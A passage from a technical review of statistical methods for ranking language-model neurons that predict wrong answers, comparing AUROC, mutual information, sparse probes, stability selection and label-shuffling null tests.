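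Rare neurons can be more useful than their AUROC suggests. Suppose a detector may flag at most 1% of right answers, and the model is wrong on 50 of 1,000 answers. The steady neuron would flag about two wrong answers and nine or ten right ones. The rare neuron would flag two or three wrong answers and, judging by the sample, almost no right ones.

Average precision puts more weight on the highest activations. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) uses it to find neurons that respond to personality concepts. To compute it, we find, for each wrong answer, the share of wrong answers among all answers with activations at least as high, then average these shares. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, a useless neuron gets about 0.50, the rare neuron 0.525 and the steady neuron about 0.63. If small random values break the rare neuron's ties, as they would in a SwiGLU model, its average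 precision rises to about 0.56, while its AUROC stays near 0.525. Average precision also depends on how common wrong answers are, so scores from balanced and unbalanced sets aren't comparable.

### Mutual information

Mutual information measures how much a neuron's activation reduces uncertainty about whether the answer is wrong. Write *Y* for the label and *B* for the activation after sorting it into bins:

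$$I(Y;B) = H(Y) - \sum_b P(B=b)\,H(Y \mid B=b)$$

*H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, *H*(*Y*) is ln 2, or 0.693 nats (1 bit), and the mutual information of a neuron that separated the groups perfectly would equal that value. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) recommended mutual information over a neuron's own entropy because a neuron can vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the class.

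For example, the rare neuron is active on 2.5% of all answers, and no uncertainty remains about whether those answers are right or wrong. Among the other 97.5%, the share of wrong answers drops only from 50% to 48.7%, which leaves 0.6928 nats of uncertainty. The mutual information is 0.6931 − 0.975 × 0.6928, or about 0.018 nats.

For a small shift between two equally large bell curves, mutual information is roughly $d^2/8$ nats. Let *u* be the activation's distance from the midpoint between the two means, in standard deviations. The probability that the answer is wrong is then about ½ + *du*/4. Moving a probability away from ½ by a small amount δ reduces entropy by about 2δ², so the reduction here is about $d^2u^2/8$, and the average of $u^2$ is close to 1. For the steady neuron, the approximation gives 0.031 nats and the exact figure is 0.030. The loud neuron has about 0.001 nats.

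The spread neuron has the highest mutual information by a wide margin, at 0.093 nats. When its activation is near zero, the answer is about twice as likely to be right as wrong. Activations above 0.8 or below -0.8 occur on nearly 5% of wrong answers and almost never on right ones. Mutual information detects any such pattern, but it has no sign, so a high score doesn't show whether the neuron is more active on wrong answers, on right answers or, as here, on neither.

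It is also biased upward when the researcher estimates it from bins. Even if activation and correctness are unrelated, the share of wrong answers will differ a little from bin to bin by luck, and every such difference adds to the score. In that case 2*N* times the estimate approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one fewer degrees of freedom than there are bins. Its average equals its degrees of freedom, so

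$$\text{average estimate under chance} \approx \frac{\text{bins} - 1}{2N}\ \text{nats}$$

With 8 bins and 2,000 answers, this bias is 0.00175 nats, more than the loud neuron's true score. With 200 answers it is 0.0175 nats, about the same as the rare neuron's true score. The bias is similar for all neurons with the same number of occupied bins, so it barely changes their ranking, but scores from data sets of different sizes need correcting before they are compared.

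Fewer bins reduce the bias but can hide real patterns. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (Kadir, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) uses 8 quantile bins, which each hold about the same number of prompts. In the running example, each bin would hold 250 answers. The steady neuron would keep about 95% of its information. But if the rare neuron's inactive values are small random numbers rather than exact zeros, its 50 informative answers share the top bin with 200 uninformative ones, and its score falls from 0.018 to about 0.002, barely above the bias. A separate bin for activations above a fixed threshold would prevent this.

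Binning takes about as long as computing AUROC, since finding the quantiles also requires a sort. Estimators that avoid bins by measuring distances between neighbouring data points are much slower.

### Jensen–Shannon divergence

Another approach compares the two distributions of activations directly. If $P_1$ and $P_0$ are the distributions on wrong and right answers, and $\pi_1$ and $\pi_0$ are weights that add up to 1, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

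$$\mathrm{JSD} = H(\pi_1 P_1 + \pi_0 P_0) - \pi_1 H(P_1) - \pi_0 H(P_0)$$

If the weights are the shares of wrong and right answers in the data, the mixture in the first term is the overall distribution of activations. The other terms give the uncertainty about the activation that remains once we know the label. The difference is mutual information, calculated as the reduction in uncertainty about the activation instead of the label. Equal weights therefore give the same ranking as mutual information when the data has as many wrong answers as right ones.

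Mutual information and the equal-weight divergence give different scores on an unbalanced set. For a small shift, mutual information is about $\pi_1 \pi_0 d^2/2$. If only 5% of answers are wrong, this is less than a fifth of the same neuron's value on a balanced set, while the equal-weight divergence doesn't change. So the equal-weight divergence is better for comparing a neuron across data sets with different error rates.

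In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) built a "separability score" from the equal-weight version. The score measures how distinctly a unit responds to each of *k* concepts, such as the four topics in a news data set. In their plots, some units' activations overlapped completely across topics and others' were clearly separate, a difference that comparing average activity can miss. The score is the square root of the divergence in bits, divided by the square root of $\log_2 k$, so it ranges from 0 to 1. With two groups, the divisor is 1.

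The square root makes small values look larger. A neuron unrelated to errors would score around 0.05 because of the bias from using 8 bins. The score also has a special rule that gives a unit a perfect 1 if all its activations belong to a single concept. If zeros don't count as activations, the rare neuron would get 1 despite being inactive on 95% of wrong answers. A researcher who uses this score for errors should drop that rule, as in the last row below.

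| Score | Loud | Steady | Spread | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | **1.00** | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Standardised difference *d* | 0.10 | **0.50** | 0 | 0.32 |
| Welch's *t* | 2.2 | **11.2** | 0 | 7.3 |
| AUROC | 0.528 | **0.638** | 0.500 | 0.525 |
| Mutual information (nats) | 0.001 | 0.030 | **0.093** | 0.018 |
| Separability score | 0.04 | 0.21 | **0.37** | 0.16 |

### How the rankings compare on real models

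The best-known comparison is from 2023. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, looked for neurons that respond to over 100 features of text, such as its programming language or a word's part of speech, in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each feature they picked the top neurons by several scores, trained a classifier on those neurons, and measured its F1 on new data. (F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases flagged; 1 is perfect.)

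| How they chose the neurons | F1 with 1 neuron | F1 with 8 neurons | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.573 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Difference in means | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| F-statistic | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| Weights of a sparse classifier | 0.818 | 0.906 | 7.8 |

With two groups, the F-statistic is the square of Student's *t*, so it ranks neurons by the size of *d*. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, dividing by the spread made almost no difference. Mutual information, estimated from neighbouring data points, took about 110 times as long to compute as the difference in means and did no better. The paper therefore recommends the difference in means when speed matters most.

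That result is weaker than it looks because Gurnee and colleagues first reduced each layer to the 1,024 neurons with the largest differences in means to save time, and only then applied the other scores. This would have excluded a neuron whose activations differ in spread but not in mean. They also chose neurons within one layer at a time, where differences of scale probably matter less than across a whole model.

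None of those features was whether the model's answer was wrong. Gurnee and colleagues came closest to testing this with true and false completions of factual statements, and they found no single "falsehood" neuron. Classifiers that used only a few neurons did poorly. Accuracy kept improving with more neurons until about 1,024, when it reached 90% in the best layer. They suspected that even this accuracy came more from detecting unexpected words than from detecting falsehood.

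Recent work shows larger disagreements between scores. Blicharz and Grunwald (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, compared AUROC with the weights of a sparse classifier for detecting AI-written text. Their "neurons" are the 9,216 entries of one token's vectors across the layers of BERT, an older language model. They kept neurons with an AUROC above 0.7 or below 0.3 that also passed a strict significance test. For each of six text generators, only 5% to 19% of the neurons that either method chose were chosen by both.

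To see which set held more of the signal, they replaced all neurons outside the set with their average values and measured how much accuracy a separate classifier lost. For text from the generator MPT, AUROC chose 784 neurons and the loss was 6.9 percentage points, while the sparse classifier chose 61 and the loss was 0.05. AUROC did better for Cohere's model, where it chose 38 neurons and the loss was 0.28 points, against 72 neurons and 1.06 points for the sparse classifier. The test may favour the sparse classifier, because the separate classifier is also a logistic regression and so weighs neurons in a similar way. Still, the 784 neurons did worse than the 61, which suggests that many neurons with a high AUROC carry the same information.

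Two studies of wrong answers point to the same redundancy. Derogar Odolou and colleagues used their scaled difference in means to choose a few thousand neurons, as many as a token's vector has entries. Classifiers trained on those neurons had AUROCs of 0.825, 0.738 and 0.753 in three models, while those trained on equally many random neurons averaged slightly higher each time, at 0.829, 0.753 and 0.768. The score still carried some information, because the lowest-ranked neurons performed near chance, and neurons with high variance but low scores reached only 0.57 to 0.60. On a separate set of trivia questions, the selected neurons beat random ones from the same layers at every size from 4 to 256, most clearly in the smallest sets.

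Vankadaru and colleagues found much the same with AUROC on medical questions in four models. Their top-ranked neurons beat random ones from the same layer mainly in sets smaller than about 50, and the difference had disappeared by about 300 neurons. Scoring each neuron separately doesn't account for two neurons carrying the same information, so the top of the list fills up with near-duplicates.

Their lists also depended on the token position. The top 50 neurons at any two positions had at most about three in common, and the correlation between the full AUROC rankings was 0.10 or less. The choice of position matters more than the choice between *d* and AUROC, which usually agree on neurons whose activations are normally distributed.

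### Which score to use

The signed AUROC is the best default for finding which neurons are *more active* on wrong answers, as in the running example, and the tie-corrected *z* and *d* should be reported with it. If *d* is large but the AUROC is close to 0.5, a few high activations are probably responsible. A histogram of the neuron's values will show whether the neuron is rarely active or a couple of odd answers produced the large *d*.

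If there are several million neurons, or the table is too large to store, a researcher can use running totals to compute the difference in means, *d* and Welch's *t* in one pass, then compute AUROC for a shortlist of several thousand neurons. The same totals give the ratio of the two standard deviations. Adding neurons with an unusual ratio to the shortlist keeps the spread neuron, which Gurnee and colleagues' comparison would have excluded.

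Mutual information suits a search for any kind of relation between a neuron's activation and whether the answer is wrong. It is a poor basis for claims about the direction of that relation, and researchers need to report the number of bins with the score. If the only suspected pattern is a difference in spread between right and wrong answers, the AUROC of each activation's distance from the neuron's median is simpler and also shows which group has the wider spread.

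For a detector that must rarely raise false alarms, the most direct score for a neuron is the share of wrong answers it flags at the permitted false-alarm rate. A detector that uses many neurons needs a method that scores them jointly, because some neurons are near-duplicates of each other.

None of these scores is a good guide to which neurons to alter. Kadir and colleagues ranked units inside attention heads both by mutual information and by how much the correct answer's probability fell when they set each unit to zero. The two rankings agreed on the top unit in only one of five models. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives a general explanation. Activations recorded on ordinary text show how a model's output varies with them, but an intervention can push them into states that ordinary text never produces, and the recordings contain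 no information about what the model outputs in those states.

Guo and colleagues tested this on features from sparse autoencoders, which represent a model's activations as many features with only a few active at once. They compared the usual scores with a gradient-based score, which estimates how much the output would change if a feature were removed. In every combination of model and task, sets of up to ten features chosen by gradient had larger effects on new prompts than sets chosen by correlation or a rank test. In most combinations, they also had larger effects than sets chosen by difference in means. Gradients or the interventions themselves are therefore better starting points for choosing neurons to switch off.

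## Scoring all neurons together with a sparse classifier

The main alternative to scoring neurons separately is to train one classifier on all of them and rank them by their weights. Researchers usually choose logistic regression with an L1 penalty, which sets most of the weights to exactly zero. They call the result a sparse probe, and Gao and colleagues used one to find the H-neurons.

### The objective

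Write $x_{ij}$ for neuron *j*'s measurement on answer *i*, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. The classifier estimates the probability that the answer is wrong as

$$p_i = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_j \theta_j x_{ij}\Big)$$

where σ is the sigmoid function, *b* is a constant and $\theta_j$ is the weight of neuron *j*. Training finds the weights that minimise

$$-\sum_i \big[y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\big] + \lambda \sum_j |\theta_j|$$

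The first sum is small when the classifier gives high probabilities to the correct labels. The second is the L1 penalty, and λ sets its strength. In most software, the user sets *C* = 1/λ instead, so a smaller *C* means a stronger penalty and the classifier uses fewer neurons.

Some penalty is necessary because, with 348,160 neurons and only 2,000 answers, countless sets of weights would label every training answer perfectly, and most would be useless on new answers. An L1 fit normally has no more non-zero weights than there are rows in the table, so in the running example it can select at most 2,000 neurons, or 0.6% of the model's neurons. This limit is part of the reason the list is short, and it would apply even if every neuron carried some of the signal.

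The length of the list also depends on *C*, and values of *C* from different studies aren't comparable because the first sum grows with the number of examples while the penalty doesn't. When Blicharz and Grunwald looked in BERT for signs of GPT-4's writing, a *C* of 0.005 selected no neurons with 500 texts and about 80 with 7,500. Raising *C* to 0.05 on the larger set selected 283.

The penalty also puts neurons with small values at a disadvantage. A neuron whose values are ten times smaller needs a weight ten times larger to have the same effect, so its penalty is ten times larger. Blicharz and Grunwald remove this disadvantage by rescaling every neuron to a standard deviation of 1 before fitting.

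### What a weight measures

At the minimum, every neuron with a non-zero weight satisfies

$$\Big|\sum_i x_{ij}\,(y_i - p_i)\Big| = \lambda$$

and for every neuron with a weight of zero, the left side is at most λ. The difference $y_i - p_i$ is how far the classifier's prediction for answer *i* is from the label. So a neuron gets a weight only if it is related to whatever the classifier still gets wrong after using all the other neurons. A neuron with a high AUROC can have a weight of zero because other neurons already supply the same information.

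A neuron with a low AUROC can also get a large weight. Suppose each question has a topic value, with a standard deviation of 1, that is unrelated to whether the model answers correctly. A "mixed" neuron's activation equals the topic value, plus 1 if the answer is wrong, which gives it an AUROC of about 0.76. A "topic" neuron's activation equals the topic value, plus only 0.2 if the answer is wrong, so its AUROC is about 0.56. Subtracting the topic neuron from the mixed one cancels the topic value and leaves 0.8 on every wrong answer and 0 on every right one. If the penalty is weak enough, the classifier will therefore give the topic neuron a large negative weight, even though that neuron is slightly more active on wrong answers.

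The sign of a neuron's weight therefore doesn't reliably show whether its activity rises or falls with hallucination. Gao and colleagues chose the neurons with positive weights for their interventions, on the grounds that these neurons' activity is positively correlated with hallucination. That is probably true of most of them, but it doesn't follow from the weights. Computing the signed AUROC of each selected neuron would take seconds and show which ones it is true of.

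### Two nearly identical neurons

If two neurons have identical activations on every answer, only the sum of their weights affects the predictions. Weights of 4 and 0, 2 and 2, or 0 and 4 therefore fit equally well, and all three have the same penalty, 4λ. Since the objective is the same for all three, the software returns whichever solution its algorithm happens to reach.

Real neurons are rarely identical, but small differences make the choice no less arbitrary. The arithmetic is exact for linear regression with an L1 penalty, and logistic regression behaves similarly. Rescale the two neurons and the label to a standard deviation of 1. Let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be the neurons' correlations with the label, with $c_1 \ge c_2 > \lambda$, and let ρ be their (positive) correlation with each other. The fit gives the weaker neuron a weight of zero whenever

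$$\frac{c_2 - \lambda}{c_1 - \lambda} \le \rho$$

Suppose ρ = 0.99, λ = 0.2, and the two neurons' correlations with the label are 0.300 and 0.298. The left side is 0.098/0.100, or 0.98, so the second neuron drops out. Yet both have an AUROC of about 0.67, and scoring them separately would rank them next to each other. With 2,000 answers, chance typically produces a difference of about 0.003 between two such correlations, which is larger than the 0.002 difference here, so another 2,000 answers could easily reverse the result.

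An L2 penalty adds up the squares of the weights instead. Weights of 4 and 0 give a penalty of 16, while 2 and 2 give only 8, so the fit divides the weight equally. This avoids the arbitrary choice but can distort the ranking. If 100 neurons are near-duplicates, each gets about a hundredth of the group's weight, and all 100 can rank below a single neuron that has no duplicates and carries less information than any of them.

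### How Gao and colleagues identified the H-neurons

Gao and colleagues trained their sparse probe on two CETT averages per response, one over its answer tokens and one over its other tokens, which gives up to 4,000 rows. According to their text, class 1 contains only the answer-token averages of wrong responses, and class 0 contains all the other averages. They put right answers in class 0 to exclude neurons that are active during any factual claim.

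The printed formula contradicts the text by assigning class 1 to the answer tokens of correct responses. Anyone who implemented it as written would select neurons that predict correct answers. The formula is probably a misprint, because the paper defines the classifier's output as the probability of a hallucination. However, one other sentence describes the neurons the paper looks for as more active on faithful outputs. The paper also defines H-neurons inconsistently, in one place as those with non-zero weights and in another as only those with positive weights.

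Because of the labelling scheme, some H-neurons may distinguish answers from surrounding words better than they distinguish wrong answers from right ones. A neuron could, for example, have an activity of 1 on the answer tokens of every response, right or wrong, and 0 on all other tokens. Its AUROC across the 4,000 rows would be 0.83, because two-thirds of the class 0 rows come from non-answer tokens. The classifier could therefore reduce its loss a great deal by giving this neuron a positive weight. Refitting the classifier on the 2,000 answer rows alone would show how many H-neurons have this problem.

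Gao and colleagues tried a range of penalties and kept the one with the highest sum of the classifier's accuracy on held-out data and the model's performance on TriviaQA with the selected neurons suppressed. This rules out sets of neurons that the model badly needs. But good trivia performance after suppression is then not independent evidence about H-neurons, because the penalty was chosen partly for it.

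They then tested the classifier on a balanced set of new answers, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. For comparison, they trained classifiers on equally many randomly chosen neurons. These are the accuracies on TriviaQA:

| Model | Neurons selected, per thousand | H-neurons | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.35 | 78.4% | 61.7% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.01 | 81.0% | 61.1% |
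| Gemma 3 4B | 0.10 | 76.9% | 62.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.18 | 83.6% | 65.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.02 | 70.1% | 56.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.01 | 82.7% | 68.4% |

The H-neurons did better in every model, by 14 to 20 percentage points, with only about 35 neurons in Gemma 3 4B and 9 in Llama 3.1 8B. So selection clearly helps, and a few neurons are enough for a useful detector.

The random neurons are just as informative as the H-neurons about how the model represents errors. Classifiers using random neurons achieved between 30% and 56% of the H-neurons' improvement over guessing. In Llama 3.3 70B, roughly 23 neurons drawn from 2.3 million were enough for 68.4% accuracy. The chance that such a draw includes any of the 23 or so H-neurons is about 1 in 4,000, so nearly all of that accuracy must come from other neurons. The signal must be widespread if almost any handful of neurons carries it. Derogar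 Odolou and colleagues drew the same conclusion when random sets of a few thousand neurons matched their selected ones. The H-neurons are a convenient sample of this signal, and their small number is little evidence of how many neurons carry it.

### How much the list changes

If the signal is widespread and many neurons are correlated, we would expect a sparse probe to select somewhat different neurons each time it is fitted. Cavus and colleagues tested this on Gemma 3 4B in three ways. They looked for unselected neurons that correlate strongly with the selected ones. They refitted the classifier on five bootstrap resamples, data sets of the original size drawn with replacement from the original answers. They also replaced the L1 penalty with an L2 penalty and compared the original list with the same number of neurons with the largest L2 weights.

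They measured agreement between resamples with the Jaccard index, the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on either.

| Questions | Neurons selected | Correlated above 0.7 with an unselected neuron | Jaccard index between resamples | Also among the top L2 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 1 |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 2 |
| NQ-Open (web searches) | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0 |

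(The trivia checks come from a repeat run, which selected ten neurons instead of nine.)

A Jaccard index of 0.47 means that two lists of ten have six or seven neurons in common, far more than chance would produce among 348,160 neurons. But any two bootstrap resamples share about 40% of the original answers, so lists from entirely separate sets of questions would probably agree less.

Changing the penalty had the largest effect, and only 3 of the 22 neurons remained afterwards. Cavus and colleagues consider this a typical sign of correlated neurons, and the arithmetic above shows why it would be. But the small overlap doesn't prove that the L1 choices were arbitrary, because an L2 fit lowers the rank of any neuron with many near-duplicates, even a very informative one.

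The correlation check needs similar caution because it looks for the single closest match among almost 350,000 neurons, and there is no comparison figure for randomly chosen neurons, which might have equally close matches. CETT could also create some of the correlation, since all neurons in a layer have the same divisor. Two neurons with a correlation of 0.7 are far from duplicates. By the rule above, the weaker one drops out only if its correlation with the label exceeds λ by less than 70% as much as the stronger one's does. The closest matches had correlations between 0.61 and 0.97, so some selected neurons have near-equivalents and others have only rough substitutes.

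Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) found a similar result in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* They trained 60 sparse probes, one for each combination of five models, six subjects and two prompt styles, and refitted each with five random seeds. The Jaccard index between neuron lists from different seeds averaged 0.467 and ranged from 0.351 to 0.640. At the average, two lists of equal length share about 64% of their neurons. They interpret this as moderate agreement that reflects real signal. The objective is convex, so a solver can't get stuck in a poor local minimum, and the random starting point shouldn't matter much. The seeds must have changed the lists some other way, such as through the data split, ties between neurons, or a solver that stopped early.

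In *We Scaled 38 Hallucination Neurons*, a replication on Gemma 3 4B, Nguyen selected 38 neurons and reached 76.5% accuracy on held-out trivia answers, almost exactly Gao and colleagues' figure. The neuron with the largest weight, number 4288 in layer 20, disappeared from the classifier when Nguyen loosened the penalty, even though a looser penalty normally admits more neurons. This can happen because a weight measures only what a neuron adds to the others, and it adds nothing once several other neurons together supply the same information. If the top-ranked neuron depends on a setting like this, we can learn little about the model from its rank.

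More data seems to make the lists of selected neurons more stable. On GPT-4's texts, Blicharz and Grunwald's Jaccard index rose from 0.43 with 1,000 texts to 0.51 with 2,000 and 0.75 with 7,500. Across their six text generators, it was between 0.46 and 0.62 with 2,000 texts, close to the figures for H-neurons. Part of the rise may be an artefact, because their pool was large enough for only one draw of 10,000, so different draws of 7,500 must have shared many texts. A stronger penalty also made the lists more stable, but it selected fewer neurons.

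### Making the selection more stable

One remedy is to fit the classifier many times and keep only the neurons it selects repeatedly. Blicharz and Grunwald ran 15 fits for each text generator and kept the neurons selected in at least 12. This left 45 to 62 of the 91 to 146 neurons that at least one fit had selected. Classifiers restricted to these neurons were 86.5% to 97.2% accurate, compared with 90.5% to 98.8% for classifiers that used all 9,216. However, for five of the six generators, replacing the neurons selected in a fit with their average values barely changed the accuracy of a classifier trained on all neurons, so a stable list can still be one of many that would work.

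Repeated fitting can discard useful neurons that are near-duplicates. If two interchangeable neurons each appear in half of the fits, a 60% threshold removes both, even though every fit included one of them. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem by using an elastic net, which adds a small L2 penalty to the L1 penalty and so tends to select correlated neurons together. They looked for neurons that predict errors in the references that Qwen2.5-32B writes from memory, with a separate classifier for each part of a reference, such as the title or the authors. They fitted each classifier on 20 random samples of half the data and kept the neurons selected in more than 60% of the fits. This left between 30 and 224 neurons with positive weights for each part, out of 1,769,472 candidates.

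This procedure, called stability selection, comes with a bound on the expected number *V* of selected neurons that have no real association:

$$E[V] \le \frac{q^2}{(2\pi - 1)\,p}$$

Here *q* is the average number of neurons selected per fit, π is the threshold and *p* is the number of candidates. With the figures above, the bound stays below one as long as each fit selects fewer than about 595 neurons. Its main assumption is that the method is equally likely to select any of the irrelevant neurons, which may not hold if activations are correlated. The bound also doesn't protect against confounds, since a confounded neuron really is associated with wrong answers.

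### A good classifier can come with a poor ranking

Researchers often judge a ranking by training a classifier on the top neurons and reporting its accuracy. Antverg and Belinkov showed that this mixes up the quality of the ranking with the quality of the classifier. They studied how multilingual BERT represents grammatical attributes such as tense and gender, in 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer. Their "neurons" were the 768 entries of a layer's output vector.

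They ranked these neurons in three ways: by the weights of a linear classifier, by a step-by-step search with a classifier that assumes activations follow a bell curve, and by difference in means. They then gave each classifier the top neurons from all three rankings, from the reversed rankings, and from a random order.

In almost half of the combinations, each ranking beat the random order, which beat the reversed rankings, as one would hope. In the others, one classifier did better with a random or even a reversed ranking than the other did with its own best ranking. The bell-curve classifier did better in some of these cases, partly because it memorised which words had which labels. With small sets, the linear classifier was also more accurate on the bell-curve method's top neurons than on its own top neurons.

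Gao and colleagues avoid the worst of this problem by comparing H-neurons with random neurons using the same kind of classifier. But random neurons are a weak baseline. A harder test would compare H-neurons with the same number of neurons chosen for the highest AUROC, or with the most stable neurons from an elastic net. If these did as well, there would be no reason to single out the H-neurons.

Antverg and Belinkov also tested whether the model uses the neurons at the top of a ranking. They shifted the top neurons' values towards their average for a different grammatical label, and counted how often the model then predicted the same word with the attribute changed, such as "slept" for "sleeps". Difference in means usually did worse than the other rankings in the classification tests, but it did best in most cases of this test. For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting its top neurons changed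 only the gender for 37% of words, compared with 29% for the linear classifier's ranking and 25% for the bell-curve method's. But the test favours difference in means, because the size of each shift is proportional to that same difference. The safer conclusion is that a ranking's classification accuracy doesn't show whether the model uses its top neurons.

### When to use joint scores

A sparse probe is the better choice for building a detector from a few neurons, because it avoids selecting neurons that carry the same information. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* describes a more direct method for when the number of neurons is fixed in advance. The method trains a classifier that can use at most *k* neurons, and training continues until there is a proof that no other set of *k* would fit the training data better. The selected neurons may vary between fits, but this matters little for a detector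 because swapping one neuron for a near-duplicate barely affects accuracy.

Scoring each neuron separately is better for finding out which neurons are more active on wrong answers, and how many there are. A sparse probe can't answer either question because it gives nearly every neuron a weight of zero. It ranks only the ten or forty neurons it selects and leaves hundreds of thousands tied. A zero weight may mean that a neuron is unrelated to errors, or that the probe selected a correlated neuron instead.

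For any claim about particular neurons, a researcher needs both the sparse probe and the individual neuron scores. The probe supplies a short list of candidates that don't merely repeat one another. For each candidate, the researcher should report its signed AUROC on wrong and right answers, the share of resamples in which the probe selected it, and the unselected neurons that correlate strongly with it. When a candidate has many close correlates, the researcher should take the whole group into the later tests, since the probe may have picked that one by chance.

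## Working out what chance alone would produce

Even if no neuron's activity were related to whether an answer is right, one neuron would still rank first by chance. To judge the top of a real ranking, we need to know how high the best of 348,160 such neurons would score on the same data.

### How high the best useless neuron scores

Start with one useless neuron, and sort the answers by its activation. Every arrangement of the wrong and right labels along the sorted list is then equally likely, as von Schroeder (2020), in *Stable Feature Selection with Applications to MALDI Imaging Mass Spectrometry Data*, notes. If there are no ties, the Mann–Whitney *U* then has the variance given earlier, and dividing its standard deviation by $n_1 n_0$ gives the standard error of the AUROC:

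$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{n_1 + n_0 + 1}{12\, n_1 n_0}}$$

This is 0.0129 with 1,000 answers in each group and 0.0409 with 100. If the scores follow a bell curve, we can work out how many of 348,160 useless neurons to expect beyond any given distance from 0.5:

| Distance from 0.5, in standard errors | AUROC with 100 answers per group | AUROC with 1,000 per group | Useless neurons at least this far out, in either direction |
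|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.526 | 15,800 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.539 | 940 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.552 | 22 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.565 | 0.2 |

If the scores are also independent, the most extreme one is on average about 4.8 standard errors from 0.5. The best useless neuron therefore has an AUROC of about 0.70 with 100 answers per group (or 0.30, if it is more active on right answers), and about 0.56 with 1,000. A neuron chosen in advance would score that far from 0.5 only about once in 600,000 tries, but the ranking takes the most extreme of 348,160 neurons.

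The highest score that chance alone would produce depends far more on the number of answers than on the number of neurons. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 19 times as many neurons as Gemma 3 4B, but if none of them carried any information, the highest score would be only 5.4 standard errors above chance, or about 0.57 with 1,000 answers per group.

*Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) measured this effect in a real model, Mistral 7B. It scored 1,024 attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. Each head's score was the correlation between how differently the head represents demographic groups and how differently those groups answer surveys. When the groups were shuffled at random, the best of the 1,024 heads still reached a correlation of 0.34 to 0.46 in the top 5% of shuffles, depending on which kinds of group were compared. Without shuffling, the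 best head scored higher than this in all six comparisons, though not always by much. For groups defined by race and religion, it reached 0.45, and about one shuffle in 65 did as well.

### Shuffling the labels

Real neurons aren't independent, so 4.8 standard errors is only a guide. Shuffling the labels gives a better answer because it uses the actual activations. For the running example:

1. Score every neuron with the true labels and record the highest score.
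2. Shuffle the 2,000 "right" and "wrong" labels among the answers, leaving each answer's row of activations as it is.
3. Score every neuron again with the shuffled labels.
4. Record only the highest of these 348,160 scores.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, say 999 times.
6. Count how many of the 999 shuffled maxima are at least as high as the true one.

Those maxima form the null distribution of the best score, and the researcher can also use them to set a threshold for keeping neurons. If neurons that are more active on right answers count too, the researcher should record the largest distance from 0.5 instead of the highest score.

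The computation takes little time because the model doesn't have to run again. Shuffling labels doesn't change the order of a neuron's activations, so the researcher sorts them only once. Computing a neuron's AUROC after each shuffle then takes about 1,000 additions, and 999 shuffles of the whole table should take minutes.

All neurons must get the same shuffle. Suppose the 348,160 neurons were really 1,000 sets of about 348 identical copies. There would be only 1,000 different scores, and the highest one produced by chance would be about 0.54 rather than 0.56. A shared shuffle gives the correct 0.54 because copies always get the same score. Separate shuffles would give the copies different scores and raise the figure to 0.56, making the test too strict.

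Separate shuffles can also make a test too lenient, for example when a researcher counts the neurons beyond a fixed score. On average, chance puts about 38 of the 348,160 neurons above 0.55 or below 0.45, whether or not they are correlated. If the neurons were independent, the count would nearly always be between 25 and 51. With the copies, it would be zero in about nine shuffles out of ten and at least 348 in the rest. A researcher who used separate shuffles would take a count of 348 as overwhelming evidence against chance, even though the copies reach that count by chance about a tenth of the time.

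Researchers in other fields follow the same rule. *GLOW* (2026), a method for analysing brain images, applies one shuffle to all locations in the brain and keeps only the maximum. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, recommend that geneticists shuffle samples rather than genes, because shuffling assumes the items are independent and genes usually aren't.

Any step that used the true labels has to be repeated in each shuffle. Suppose a researcher saves time by keeping only the 1,024 neurons with the largest differences in means, then shuffling the labels for those neurons alone. Even if all 348,160 neurons are useless, the best will be about 4.8 standard errors from zero, because it was selected from the full set. The best of 1,024 under shuffling will be only about 3.4 standard errors from zero, so the winner will wrongly look significant. *GLOW* has the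 same problem because it builds the regions it tests from the data, so it rebuilds them after each shuffle.

The neurons' scores also need to be on a common scale before the largest is recorded in each shuffle. The earlier "loud" neuron's activation has a standard deviation of 10, so chance alone typically gives it a difference in means of about 0.45. The "steady" neuron's real difference of 0.10 could never pass a threshold set by those shuffles. AUROC fixes this problem, but the "rare" neuron's AUROC of 0.525 is well below the 0.56 that chance produces. Its tie-corrected *z* of 7.2 is far above 4.8, so it would pass if the largest *z* were recorded in each shuffle instead.

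Beating the shuffles shows that a neuron's activation is related to correctness in some way, but not quite that its true AUROC differs from 0.5. Both the formula and the shuffles assume that a useless neuron has the same distribution of activations on wrong and right answers. In *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Test of No Group Discrimination*, Grendár (2025) simulated two groups of 1,000 with the same mean but standard deviations of 0.1 and 3. The AUROC still averaged 0.5, but its standard deviation was 0.0155 instead of the 0.0129 that the formula gives.

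That was an extreme case. For a neuron with twice the spread on wrong answers, Grendár's more general formula gives 0.0134, close to the usual formula's result. The problem is worse when the groups are unequal. With 100 wrong answers and 1,900 right ones, the same neuron has a true standard error of 0.0386, but the usual formula gives 0.0296, so a *z* of 4 should be about 3.
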